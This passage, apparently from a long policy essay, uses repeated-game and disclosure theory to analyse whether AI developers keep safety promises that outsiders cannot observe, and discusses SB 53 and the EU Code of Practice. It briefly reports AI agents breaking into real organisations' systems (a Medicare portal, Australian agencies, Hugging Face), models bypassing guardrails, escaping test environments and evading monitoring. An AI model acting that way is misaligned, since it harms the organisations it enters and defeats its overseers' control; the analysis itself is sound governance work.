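These cases are a poor sample of hidden breaches, because each became known through unusual events. The missing approval in India came out because a researcher left OpenAI and spoke to a newspaper, and because a billionaire who runs a competing company sued OpenAI. The Medicare and Anthropic incidents came out because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI searched its old records and found the Australian break-ins, and Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack. OpenAI had missed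 the attack, as iTnews reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, so if Hugging Face had had weaker security staff, the public might still not know about any of these incidents.

The sample also over-represents companies that look for incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, about one in 23,500. A developer that read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have found none. OpenAI and Anthropic may have the longest public lists of such incidents simply because they searched harder or disclosed more of what they found.

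Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI left out one Australian incident because it seemed consistent with public access and so did not meet the company's criterion for disclosure. That may be reasonable, but outsiders can't judge how well a criterion works if they see only the cases that meet it. On October 2, after the apology, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

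The known cases probably look worse in some ways than the average hidden one. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an Axios report that companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed their guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to evade monitoring. Most are not known to have harmed anyone, many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. People outside the company have no reason to investigate an incident that does no damage.

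The delays in known cases also understate how long breaches tend to stay hidden, because a breach that will take twenty years to surface isn't known yet. If 100 hidden breaches all happened two years ago, and each had a 2% chance of exposure per year, about four would be public by now, after an average delay of about one year. Someone who knew only those four might conclude that breaches come out within a year or so, although at this rate exposure would take 50 years on average. She also couldn't estimate the total number of breaches from those four without knowing the rate of exposure, which nobody has measured.

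### Why silence doesn't prove guilt

If outsiders can't see what a company is hiding, they could assume the worst whenever it says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed in 1981 that this can be rational when sellers know the quality of their goods and can choose to prove it to buyers. Their argument is now known as unravelling.

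Suppose every AI company has run the same safety test, and the possible scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 are equally common. A company can publish its true score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. Customers trust each company according to the score they expect it to have.

If every company stays silent, customers assume each has the average score, which is 50. Companies with 70 or 90 lose by staying silent, so they publish. Customers work out that the companies still silent have 10, 30 or 50, and lower their estimate to 30. Now companies with 50 do better by publishing. That leaves only scores of 10 and 30, with an average of 20, so companies with 30 publish as well. In the end only companies with 10 are silent, and customers know it. Nobody has to order the companies to disclose their scores, because at each step the best of the silent ones want to distinguish themselves.

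The argument depends on customers knowing that every company has a score. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops this assumption in a model of managers and investors. A manager sometimes has relevant information and sometimes doesn't, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

The same happens in the example if only half of the companies have run the test. Of 100 companies, 50 have no score, and 10 have each of the five scores. Customers expect an untested company to be average, so they would give it a 50 if they knew it was untested. The companies with 50, 70 and 90 publish, as before. The silent group now consists of the 50 untested companies, 10 companies with a score of 10 and 10 with a score of 30. Customers therefore expect a silent company to have

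(50 × 50 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 70 ≈ 41

A company with 30 is better off keeping quiet and getting the benefit of a 41. The unravelling stops there, and 20 companies successfully hide their bad results among 50 that have nothing to hide. How far it gets depends on how many companies customers believe have run the test:

| Companies out of 100 that ran the test | Scores that companies keep quiet about | Score customers expect of a silent company | Silent companies that are hiding a score |
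|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 of 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 24 | 18 of 28 |
| 50 | 10 and 30 | 41 | 20 of 70 |
| 10 | 10 and 30 | 49 | 4 of 94 |

When hardly anyone runs the test, a company loses almost nothing by staying silent. A company that runs a test nobody has heard of is close to the bottom row. Customers who punished every silent company in that row would treat 90 companies unfairly to catch four.

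A company that hasn't run an important safety test doesn't deserve to count as average if it promised to publish the score, as a limit like xAI's would require. But most promises are only to test thoroughly, and no company runs every conceivable test. If a company publishes nothing about a particular test, such as one of a model's skill at persuading voters, a customer can't infer much from that. The company may also be keeping quiet to avoid helping someone misuse the model.

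Silence about internal incidents is even more ambiguous. A company that reports none may have had none, may be hiding some, or may not have looked. Between April and late July, Anthropic said nothing about its models entering real systems because it didn't know they had. A company with flawless oversight can't prove that nothing happened, so it can't distinguish itself from the others the way the company with a score of 90 can.

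Anthropic searched its records and found something embarrassing to report, while a rival that never searched can honestly say that it knows of no incidents. If outsiders punish disclosed incidents without asking who has searched, companies will learn not to review their logs. Outsiders would do better to ask each company how many of its records it has reviewed and how, and to be more suspicious of a company that won't answer. Every company knows whether it has searched, so unravelling is more likely to work for searches than for incidents.

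Real people may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes, even when they know that the evidence exists. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of this. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew that there was always a number to reveal. Players still withheld low numbers fairly often, and they earned more by doing so because the others guessed too high when they heard nothing. Customers of AI companies have much less practice at interpreting silence than laboratory players, who repeat the game over many rounds.

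### Hidden entries on a leaderboard

A well-documented case of withheld results concerns rankings rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a leaderboard that companies advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues showed that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4.

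Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If the standard error of a score is 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart. Companies also gain legitimately by finding the version that really is best. But a visitor who saw one score on the leaderboard could not tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

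The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. They said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that testing beforehand helps companies find the version people prefer. If the published score is based on votes collected after the release, most of the luck should disappear from it, but visitors still wouldn't learn how many other versions the company had tried.

Singh and colleagues could count the private versions because these were answering questions on a public website. The researchers took part in the voting and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. When a company runs 27 versions of a biological weapons test on its own servers, outsiders cannot use this method because they have no access to the models.

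## What repeated-game enforcement needs from a signal

A simple model shows, for each class of breach, how large a temptation the threat of losing trust can overcome. It follows *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005), which studies one long-lived player facing a series of partners who each care only about the present deal. Here the long-lived player is an AI developer and the partners are its customers.

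### A model of lost trust

Time is divided into periods, such as the months between major releases. The developer earns an extra v = 1 in each period that outsiders trust it. In any period, it can gain a further g by breaking its promise. At the end of the period, outsiders see a bad signal with probability p if the developer kept its promise and q if the developer broke it. After a bad signal, outsiders permanently stop trusting the developer.

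The developer values later earnings less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar in the next period is worth today, and here it is 0.9.

Let V be the value of being trusted, for a developer that always keeps its promise. The developer earns v now. With probability 1 − p it is still trusted next period, when its position is worth V again:

V = v + δ(1 − p)V, so V = v / (1 − δ(1 − p))

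A breach brings in g immediately and raises the chance of losing trust from p to q. The developer would lose next period's V, which is worth δV today, so a breach costs it δ(q − p)V on average. It keeps its promise if g is no larger than this cost. Substituting for V gives the largest gain that the threat can deter:

δ(q − p)v / (1 − δ(1 − p))

The limit is the same for a developer that plans to breach in every period, because if the first breach doesn't benefit it, later ones don't either. Fudenberg and Levine's condition for sustaining trust is a rearrangement of the same inequality.

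With δ = 0.9, the classes come out very differently:

| Class of breach | p | q | Value of being trusted | Largest deterred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly checkable | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Noisily signalled, fair signal | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5.3 | 1.42 |
| Noisily signalled, faint signal | 0.20 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| Hidden | any value | same as p | 10 at most | 0 |

The fair signal has the same rates as the first-day jailbreak in the earlier example. The faint signal might be an embarrassing bug, which careless companies have only slightly more often than careful ones. Less frequent reports or slower detection would change every number greater than zero.

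Suppose trust brings a developer $20 million in extra profit per period. The threat of losing that profit can deter a breach worth up to $180 million if the breach is checkable, up to about $28 million if it gives a fair signal, and up to about $1.3 million if it gives a faint one.

If one breach is worth more to a developer than nine periods of trust, the developer will openly break even a checkable promise and accept the consequences.

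A breach that almost always stays secret is near the bottom of the table. In the earlier example about internal agents, 0.75% of oversight lapses became public. If outsiders never wrongly accuse a company (p = 0) and a lapse has that chance of becoming public within the same period, the largest deterred gain is 0.07, about the same as for the faint signal. A developer would have to value its future very highly for such a small risk of exposure to affect its decisions.

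### What patience can and cannot do

A more patient developer has more to lose, so one might expect patience to make up for a poor signal. It does so only up to a point:

| Largest deterred gain | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | As δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly checkable | 1 | 9 | 99 | no upper limit |
| Fair signal | 0.27 | 1.42 | 2.72 | 3 |
| Faint signal | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
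| Hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the formula's limits as δ approaches 1. The denominator approaches p, so when v is 1 the expression approaches (q − p)/p, which is the likelihood ratio q/p minus one. The fair signal is four times as likely after a breach, so its limit is 3, and the faint signal is 1.1 times as likely, so its limit is 0.1.

False alarms cause this ceiling. With the fair signal, a developer that never breaks its promise still loses trust after ten periods on average, so it doesn't expect to be trusted in the distant future, however much it cares about it. A breach raises the risk of losing those ten periods by 30 percentage points, which is an expected loss of three periods of trust. There is no such ceiling when breaches are checkable, because an honest developer can expect to keep its customers' trust indefinitely.

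An impatient developer responds mainly to the gap between q and p, since it cares about the chance of being caught now, while a patient one responds mainly to their ratio. This affects how outsiders should combine signals. Suppose they can see two independent signals, each as good as the fair one, and withdraw trust only when both are bad. A false alarm then has a 1% chance, and a breach triggers the punishment 16% of the time. At δ = 0.9 the largest deterred gain is 1.24, slightly worse than with one signal. At δ = 0.99 it is about 7.5, compared with 2.72 for one signal. Waiting for a second bad signal is therefore a good policy towards a patient developer but a slightly poor one towards an impatient developer.

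Enforcement also depends on whether outsiders react to bad news or to the absence of good news. If an incident strikes 10% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones per period, outsiders who leave after an incident can deter a gain of up to 0.95 at δ = 0.9. If instead 30% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones earn an outside expert's praise per period, outsiders who leave whenever there is no praise can deter a gain of only up to 0.25, because they also leave 70% of the careful companies. Fudenberg and Levine find a similar contrast when players observe rare events at very short intervals. Trust can then survive if the events are bad news, but it collapses if they are good news, because outsiders would have to punish almost constantly.

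### Why outsiders have to punish false alarms

If the threat of punishment works, the developer never breaks its promise, and every bad signal is a false alarm. Outsiders who understand the situation know this. But if they excuse bad signals for that reason, the developer can break its promise without being punished, and it will start doing so.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel. The member companies agree to produce little so that the price stays high, but none of them can see how much the others produce. When the price falls, a member may have cheated, or demand may have been weak. In their model, the companies keep production low until the price falls below a certain level, then all produce more for a fixed number of periods, which amounts to a price war. These price wars happen even though nobody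 has cheated, because without them the companies would have a reason to cheat.

The evidence is more mixed for a real cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railroads that fixed prices in the 1880s. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports in its literature review that Glenn Ellison found the cartel's prices were close to the monopoly level, but that the price wars he estimated were too weak to deter cheating. He also found signs of secret price cuts, which Green and Porter's model doesn't predict.

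In the model, customers leave after a bad signal even if they believe the developer kept its word. This is rational because everyone understands that trust ends after a bad signal, so the developer has no further reason to be careful. Real customers have a more natural reason to leave, because a bad signal makes them more suspicious, as in the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule. But the threat of losing customers is weaker if they are already confident that the company is careful, so a company with an excellent reputation might find it easier to get away with a breach.

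With the fair signal and δ = 0.9, false alarms leave a developer that always keeps its promise with only 53% of what permanent trust would be worth to it. Outsiders can reduce this loss by forgiving some bad signals. Wolitzky (2024) calls this policy a tolerant grim trigger in *Lectures 5–6*, his notes for an MIT course. Under an ordinary grim trigger, outsiders punish forever after the first bad signal.

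If the temptation is g = 1, for instance, outsiders can forgive a random 44% of bad signals and leave after the other 56%. This is just enough to deter the breach, and the developer now gets 67% of the value of permanent trust. But forgiveness also weakens the threat. If the temptation were 1.1, outsiders this tolerant could not deter the breach, although outsiders who forgave nothing could.

Fudenberg and Levine's model gives the smallest possible loss from false alarms, when outsiders punish no more than they need to. Per period, it is

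pg / (q − p)

The discount factor doesn't appear in this expression because two effects cancel out. Outsiders can forgive a more patient developer more often, but the developer loses more each time they leave. For the fair signal the loss is a third of g. For the faint signal it is ten times g, so outsiders would have to destroy half the value of trust to prevent a breach worth a twentieth of one period's trust. They would probably do better to leave such a promise unenforced and look for a better signal.

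### A bound on every possible punishment

Outsiders could try more complicated rules than leaving after one bad signal. They could keep a running score, for example, or punish for a while and then return. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a bound that covers all such rules, whether everyone sees the same signals or each player sees different ones:

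deviation gain ≤ √[(δ / (1 − δ)) × detectability × payoff variance]

The deviation gain is what a player could gain by breaking the agreement, like g in the worked model. The first factor under the root measures patience and equals 9 when δ = 0.9.

Detectability measures how much a breach changes the distribution of signals. For each possible signal, take the difference between its probabilities with and without the breach, divide by its probability without the breach, and square the result. Detectability is the average of these squares when the promise is kept. Statisticians call it the chi-squared divergence. When there is only one bad signal, which either appears or doesn't, it simplifies to

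(q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Detectability is 0.3² / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1 for the fair signal and 0.02² / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.0025 for the faint one, which is 400 times less. Because the bound contains a square root, the faint signal's incentive is about 20 times weaker if the other two factors stay the same. Detectability is zero for a hidden breach, since q equals p. For a checkable breach, detectability grows without limit as p approaches zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat perfect observation as a limiting case of their theorem.

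The payoff variance measures how much the developer's earnings fluctuate over the game. If customers stay whatever happens, earnings don't respond to signals, and even an excellent signal provides no incentive. The bound therefore also covers cases like xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, where the breach was easy to see but outsiders seem to have done little about it.

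All three quantities in the bound are averages over the whole game, including the time after trust has ended. In the worked model with the fair signal, the developer is trusted for 53% of the time, with later periods discounted. A breach can bring a gain, or be detected, only during that time. The payoff variance is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.25. With these numbers, the bound on the largest deterred gain is about 2.1, compared with the 1.42 that the model achieves. For the faint signal, the bound is 0.12 and the model achieves 0.06.

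For a hidden breach, the right-hand side is zero at any level of patience, because the developer's conduct affects its future only through the signals that outsiders see. If every signal is equally likely whether the developer keeps the promise or breaks it, the developer faces the same mixture of rewards and punishments in both cases. Harsher punishments don't help, because they would fall on an honest developer exactly as often as on a dishonest one.

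Outsiders can't solve this problem by pooling what they know, either. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their bound for a version of the game in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player. If no signal depends on the breach, collecting them all doesn't help the mediator detect it.

The bound also shows how patience and detectability trade off. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that players behave almost as they would in a single encounter when detectability is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9, the discount rate is 0.1, so the fair signal's detectability is ten times the discount rate and the faint signal's is a fortieth of it. For the faint signal to reach the same ratio, the discount rate would have to fall to 0.00025, which means valuing the next period's dollar at 99.975 cents.

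*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) uses a measure from privacy research for how much public signals reveal about any one player's conduct. If the signals reveal very little, then at a fixed discount factor the players behave almost as they would if they never met again. A breach with a very faint signal is therefore nearly as hard to deter as a hidden one.

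### When one company's loss is another's gain

In the worked model, even a very patient developer facing the fair signal can't come close to full cooperation. If its temptation is 1, it loses a third of the value of trust to false alarms however patient it is, and if its temptation is above 3, it can't be trusted at all. This ceiling on noisy signals seems to contradict a well-known theorem. In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed that sufficiently patient players can come very close to full cooperation even if they see each other's conduct only through noise.

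The difference lies in where the punished player's losses go. Wolitzky explains it with two partners who each choose whether to work or shirk. Each earns 2 if both work and nothing if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose first that they see one signal about the whole partnership, with the same rates as the fair signal, so a bad result has a 10% chance if both work and a 40% chance if one shirks. They don't know whom to blame, so they can only threaten to stop working together. False alarms then lower each partner's average payoff by a third of a unit per period, so even very patient partners can't average more than about 1.67.

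Suppose each partner has a separate signal with the same rates, and whoever gets a bad signal pays the other $3.33. Shirking raises the chance of paying by 30 percentage points, which costs $1 on average and cancels the gain from shirking. False alarms still happen, but the payments even out over time and both partners keep an average of $2. Patient partners don't need to use money, since the one with the bad signal can do more of the work later.

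Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem requires signals that let the players tell one player's breach from another's, so that they can punish one player by rewarding another. In the worked model, no other long-lived player receives what the developer loses when it loses trust, so each false alarm destroys some of the value that the arrangement was supposed to protect. Fudenberg and Levine give the same explanation for why one long-lived player who deals with short-lived partners does worse.

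AI developers might get some of the benefits of transfers if customers moved their business from one developer to its rival after a bad signal, and moved it back after a bad signal about the rival. Two careful developers would each gain about as much business as they lost, so false alarms would do them little harm in the long run, and outsiders could threaten larger penalties. This works only if the two developers' models are about equally good and customers are willing to return. It fails if bad news makes people trust AI companies less in general. Each developer would also profit from bad news about the other, and might help to spread it.

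The more hopeful theory fits agreements among developers better than promises to the public. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) analyses companies that agree to tell each other about cyberattacks and weaknesses in their defences. Each company benefits from the others' disclosures but would rather not reveal its own embarrassing problems. A rating system gives everyone an imperfect signal of how honestly each member has reported. Because all the members are long-lived and each has information the others want, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem applies, and sufficiently patient companies can sustain full disclosure. Naghizadeh and Liu show that members can also do without a public rating if they can tell each other which companies they suspect.

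The developers' White House commitment to share information about risks resembles this agreement. The public can't see what they tell each other, but the recipients may have some idea whether a rival's reports are complete. The companies may therefore still be able to enforce the commitment among themselves, even though breaches are hidden from the public.

Punishing the whole industry for one company's bad signal is much less promising. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent fair signal, and the public stops trusting all of them if any signal is bad. Even if all five are careful, they have a 41% chance of losing that trust in each period. A single breach raises the chance to 61%. At δ = 0.9, the largest gain that punishment can deter falls from 1.42 under individual punishment to 0.38, and with 20 developers it falls to 0.04.

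Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that this weakness is general. When each member's conduct has its own random noise, large groups can't rely on collective punishment unless their members are extremely patient. Otherwise, these groups need precise information about each member's conduct, and penalties aimed at whoever broke the rules. One example in the paper is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 members. It can impound an offender's syrup, so producers don't have to worry that someone else's cheating will end the whole arrangement.

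### Cooperation under noise in the laboratory

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory on 240 students recruited at Ohio State University. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each earned 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 28 and the other 15. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ended, the students moved on to new partners.

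The players couldn't see each other's choices. They both saw a signal, a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had, plus random noise. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the noise between groups. They also ran a version in which players changed partners after every round, and another with no signal. The players learned their earnings only after a game ended, so they couldn't use them to work out what a partner had done.

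In the results below, 0 means players earned what they would have if both had always cheated, and 1 means they earned as much as if both had always cooperated.

| Version of the game | Highest score in theory | Average score of the students |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low noise (standard deviation 1.4) | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium noise (5.7) | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise (14.1) | 0 | 0.467 |
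| New partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |

The theoretical scores agree with the worked model. Cheating gains a player 3 points, and continued cooperation is worth 9 points per round more than mutual cheating, so the temptation is a third of the value of trust. With low noise, a result poor enough to trigger punishment is 7.4 times as likely after one player cheats. The formula for the loss from false alarms gives 0.05, so the highest possible score is 0.95. With medium noise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.65 and the highest possible score is 0.49. With high noise, the ratio is only 1.22. The largest gain that punishment can deter is then 0.22 of the value of trust, which is less than a third, so in theory cooperation would fail however patient the players were.

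The students cooperated less as the noise increased, and the differences were statistically significant at every step from no noise to high noise. As they played more games, they cooperated more in the versions where the theory allowed cooperation and less in the others. By the last game, 85% of players in the first three versions began by cooperating, compared with 41% in the other three. With high noise, the students did not do significantly better than players who changed partners every round.

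But the theory was wrong about the amount of cooperation. The students scored below the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and above it when the signal was poor. Even with no signal, they got more than a quarter of the benefit of full cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that some players chose the wrong action by mistake, which would reduce cooperation when it was the best strategy and increase it when it wasn't. Some students may also have disliked cheating. AI developers may likewise keep some hidden promises out of conscience or habit rather than fear of losing trust.

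The students were also more forgiving than the worked model assumes. In most versions, a simple rule best described their behaviour: cooperate if the latest number was high enough, and otherwise cheat. A player who followed this rule returned to cooperation as soon as the numbers improved. In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) also found more lenient strategies under noisy monitoring than under perfect monitoring, which limited the damage noise did to cooperation. If customers behave similarly, careful developers will lose less from false alarms, but the threat will also deter less than the model's figures suggest.

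It isn't clear how far these results apply to companies. The students earned between about $20 and $37, and Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs known to encourage cooperation. Each player could both cheat and punish, whereas customers can punish a developer but have made it no safety promise to break. The experiment is better evidence that noise weakens cooperation than it is of the size of that effect in the AI industry.

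### Where AI developers don't fit the model

The model assumes the rules stay the same from one period to the next. The gain from a breach may grow as AI models become more valuable, so a promise that is easily worth keeping today may not be in two years. The developer may also expect the game to end. If it has a 30% chance each period of winning a lasting lead and no longer needing anyone's trust, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63. The largest gain that can be deterred then falls from 9 to 1.7 for a checkable breach, and from 1.42 to 0.44 for one with a fair signal. The developer can also rewrite the promise, which the model doesn't allow.

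The model also assumes that all outsiders see the same signal and act on it together. But some customers never hear the news, and others hear it but stay because they like the product. The largest gain that can be deterred is proportional to the value at stake, so if only one customer in five ever leaves over a broken safety promise, the limits fall to 1.8 for checkable breaches and 0.28 for fair signals. The tolerant version of the rule, which forgives some signals at random, requires even more coordination because customers would have to agree on which ones to forgive. A widely respected rating could help them agree, even if it contained only information they could have found themselves.

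Customers in the game-theoretic model lose nothing by leaving a developer they no longer trust, because they expect it to be careless. A real customer may have built its software around one company's AI and may not believe that the next company is any more careful. Large business customers also differ from those in the model, but in a way that helps enforcement. They deal with the same developer for years, so they can reward good conduct with, for example, a longer contract.

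In the model, a developer either keeps its promise or breaks it. A real company can instead cut its testing by 5%, which saves less money but also changes the signals less. In the worked model, a halfway breach with half the gain and half the increase in risk would be exactly as tempting as a full one. But if small cuts save a lot of money before they cause any visible trouble, outsiders may deter gross neglect but not a steady decline in quality.

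The developer and its customers may estimate p and q differently, but only the developer's estimates affect whether it is deterred. A developer that overestimates its chance of being caught will keep promises it could get away with breaking, and one that is confident it can hide a breach may break a promise even though the signal would expose it.

The developer can also change these probabilities. It can lower q by leaving an awkward test result out of a system card, or by asking the people who know about a lapse to keep quiet. It can lower p by testing more thoroughly than it promised, which reduces false alarms. A developer that expects to keep its word benefits from a clearer signal because it loses less to false alarms. With the fair signal, cutting p from 10% to 5% while q stays at 40% would raise the value of being trusted from 5.3 to 6.9, and the largest deterred gain from 1.42 to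 2.17.

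## Ways to reach hidden breaches

A hidden breach changes nothing that outsiders see, so it can't change how they treat the company. The threat of losing their trust therefore doesn't deter such breaches.

The argument is sound if the breach stays hidden, but an employee may reveal it, or a law may give inspectors access to the developer's offices. Outsiders may also try to infer hidden conduct from what they can observe.

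The argument also covers only punishment. A developer may protect its models' weights without any threat of punishment, because it doesn't want a rival to steal them. But self-interest is a weaker safeguard where most of the harm would fall on other people, as it would if a thief used a model to make a weapon.

### Judging a company by what it does in public

Diners who can't see a restaurant's kitchen sometimes judge it by how clean the toilets are. This is reasonable if the same manager sets the standards for both. It stops working once restaurant owners know about it, because they can keep the toilets clean and neglect the kitchen, which costs more to clean.

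Suppose half of all developers are conscientious about everything, and the other half are opportunists who keep a promise only when doing so benefits them. The conscientious developers miss a public deadline 5% of the time, by mistake, and the opportunists miss it half the time. An outsider who sees a developer miss a deadline should then put the chance that it is an opportunist at 91%. If the developer meets the deadline, the chance falls to 34%. But suppose the opportunists learn that customers judge their hidden conduct this way. If publishing a document on time costs $200,000 and neglecting internal monitoring saves $10 million, they will start publishing on time and go on neglecting the monitoring. Outsiders will then be unable to use the deadline to distinguish the two groups.

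Game theorists have studied how far a good reputation can discipline a company that isn't conscientious by nature. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine assume that customers give some chance, however small, to the possibility that a company always keeps its word. If the company behaves well while customers expect it to cheat, the signals will keep surprising them, and they will gradually trust it more. The number of times they can be greatly surprised is limited, so a patient company can wait for their trust and end up doing almost as well as if it could have bound itself to good conduct from the start.

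That result depends on signals that distinguish good conduct from bad. If customers can't see whether a company keeps a promise, nothing will correct them when they wrongly suspect a breach or wrongly assume there is none. The company therefore gains no trust by keeping the promise.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that a reputation may not last even when the signals are informative. A company can cheat occasionally when its customers are almost certain of its honesty, because they will attribute a bad signal to chance. But the signals accumulate, and customers eventually learn that the company was never unconditionally honest. This can take a long time, and a change of management may restart the process by making customers uncertain about the company's character again.

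Judging developers by their visible conduct helps outsiders choose between them more than it deters any one developer from hidden breaches. A customer who avoids companies that miss deadlines may end up with a more conscientious supplier. But an opportunistic company still has no reason to keep promises it can break unseen, unless breaking them makes it more likely to break visible ones later. That could happen if engineers who get used to skipping internal reviews also become careless with published work, which would give outsiders weak and late evidence of the hidden breach.

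Outsiders learn more from records that a company could publish honestly only if it had kept the hidden promise, such as a dated list of tests. For example, a developer that reviews every alert about its internal agents could easily publish a monthly count of alerts, reviews and delays, but one that ignores the alerts would have to invent the count. Publishing an invented count might break the law in California, where SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks.

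### Leaks and whistleblowers

If a breach has a 2% chance of ever becoming public, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain to deter it (1 / 0.02 = 50). In the earlier example, skipping a month of tests was worth $50 million, so the combined reactions of customers, staff and investors would have to cost the developer more than $2.5 billion. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would add $20,000 to the expected cost. In the model of lost trust, where the worst penalty is worth nine periods of trust, a 2% chance of exposure deters gains worth at most 0.18 periods of trust.

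Delay makes this worse. Sworn testimony about Microsoft's test in India came about three and a half years after the test. If a breach has a 2% chance overall of being penalized, and the penalty would come that late, a developer that discounts the future by 10% a year would be deterred only by a penalty about 70 times the gain. If the chance were instead 2% in every year, for as long as somebody remembers the breach, a penalty six times the gain would be enough, as long as the people who decide on the breach care what happens to the company decades later.

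Some accusations are also false. If outsiders believe false accusations against 1% of the companies that kept the promise, the penalty has to rise to 100 times the gain, and honest companies would then lose as much on average as a breach would have earned them.

Raising the chance of exposure seems more promising than raising the penalty. If each person who knows of a breach has a 0.5% chance of speaking out, independently of the others, a secret among four people has about a 2% chance of getting out. Among 100 people the chance is 39%, and a penalty of about two and a half times the gain is enough to deter a breach. Employees' decisions aren't really independent, because they are bound by the same confidentiality agreements and often hope their shares will rise. And as developers hand more of their internal work to AI agents, fewer people will know what happened.

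Companies can also discourage staff from talking. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

*Artificial intelligence models*, an official California Legislature analysis of SB 53, says the bill gives enhanced protections to employees who report safety violations. A developer may not stop employees responsible for managing the most serious risks from reporting a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. Because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, these protections cover reports of hidden breaches of those frameworks. They don't cover reports that a developer broke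 a promise made only in a voluntary policy, unless the conduct also creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Journalists aren't on the list of protected recipients. The California Legislature also exempted these employees' reports from public-records requests, so when a whistleblower follows the statute and informs officials, customers will learn of the breach only if the officials act on it in public.

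### Reports that go to officials

Under SB 53, developers must also report some incidents themselves. A large developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services what happened and when, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The think tank Brookings says the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The California Legislature lets developers confidentially submit their summaries of internal-use risks to the same office.

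In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test signatories' models. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models.

| Provision | What becomes visible, and to whom | What stays hidden |
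|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services learns that an incident happened | Incidents the company hasn't discovered or that fall outside the definition; individual reports, from the public |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | The same office sees the company's own view of its internal risks | The evidence behind that view; the whole summary, from the public |
| SB 53 whistleblower protections | The attorney general or a federal authority hears what an employee knows | Whatever no protected employee knows or dares to report |
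| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators see how a model behaves, and the AI Office sees the company's report | Much of the report, from the public; internal practices that model tests don't reveal |

SB 53, as California enacted it, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company whose model weights are stolen may therefore have nothing to report if nobody is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the Medicare portal, so that incident probably fell outside the definition.

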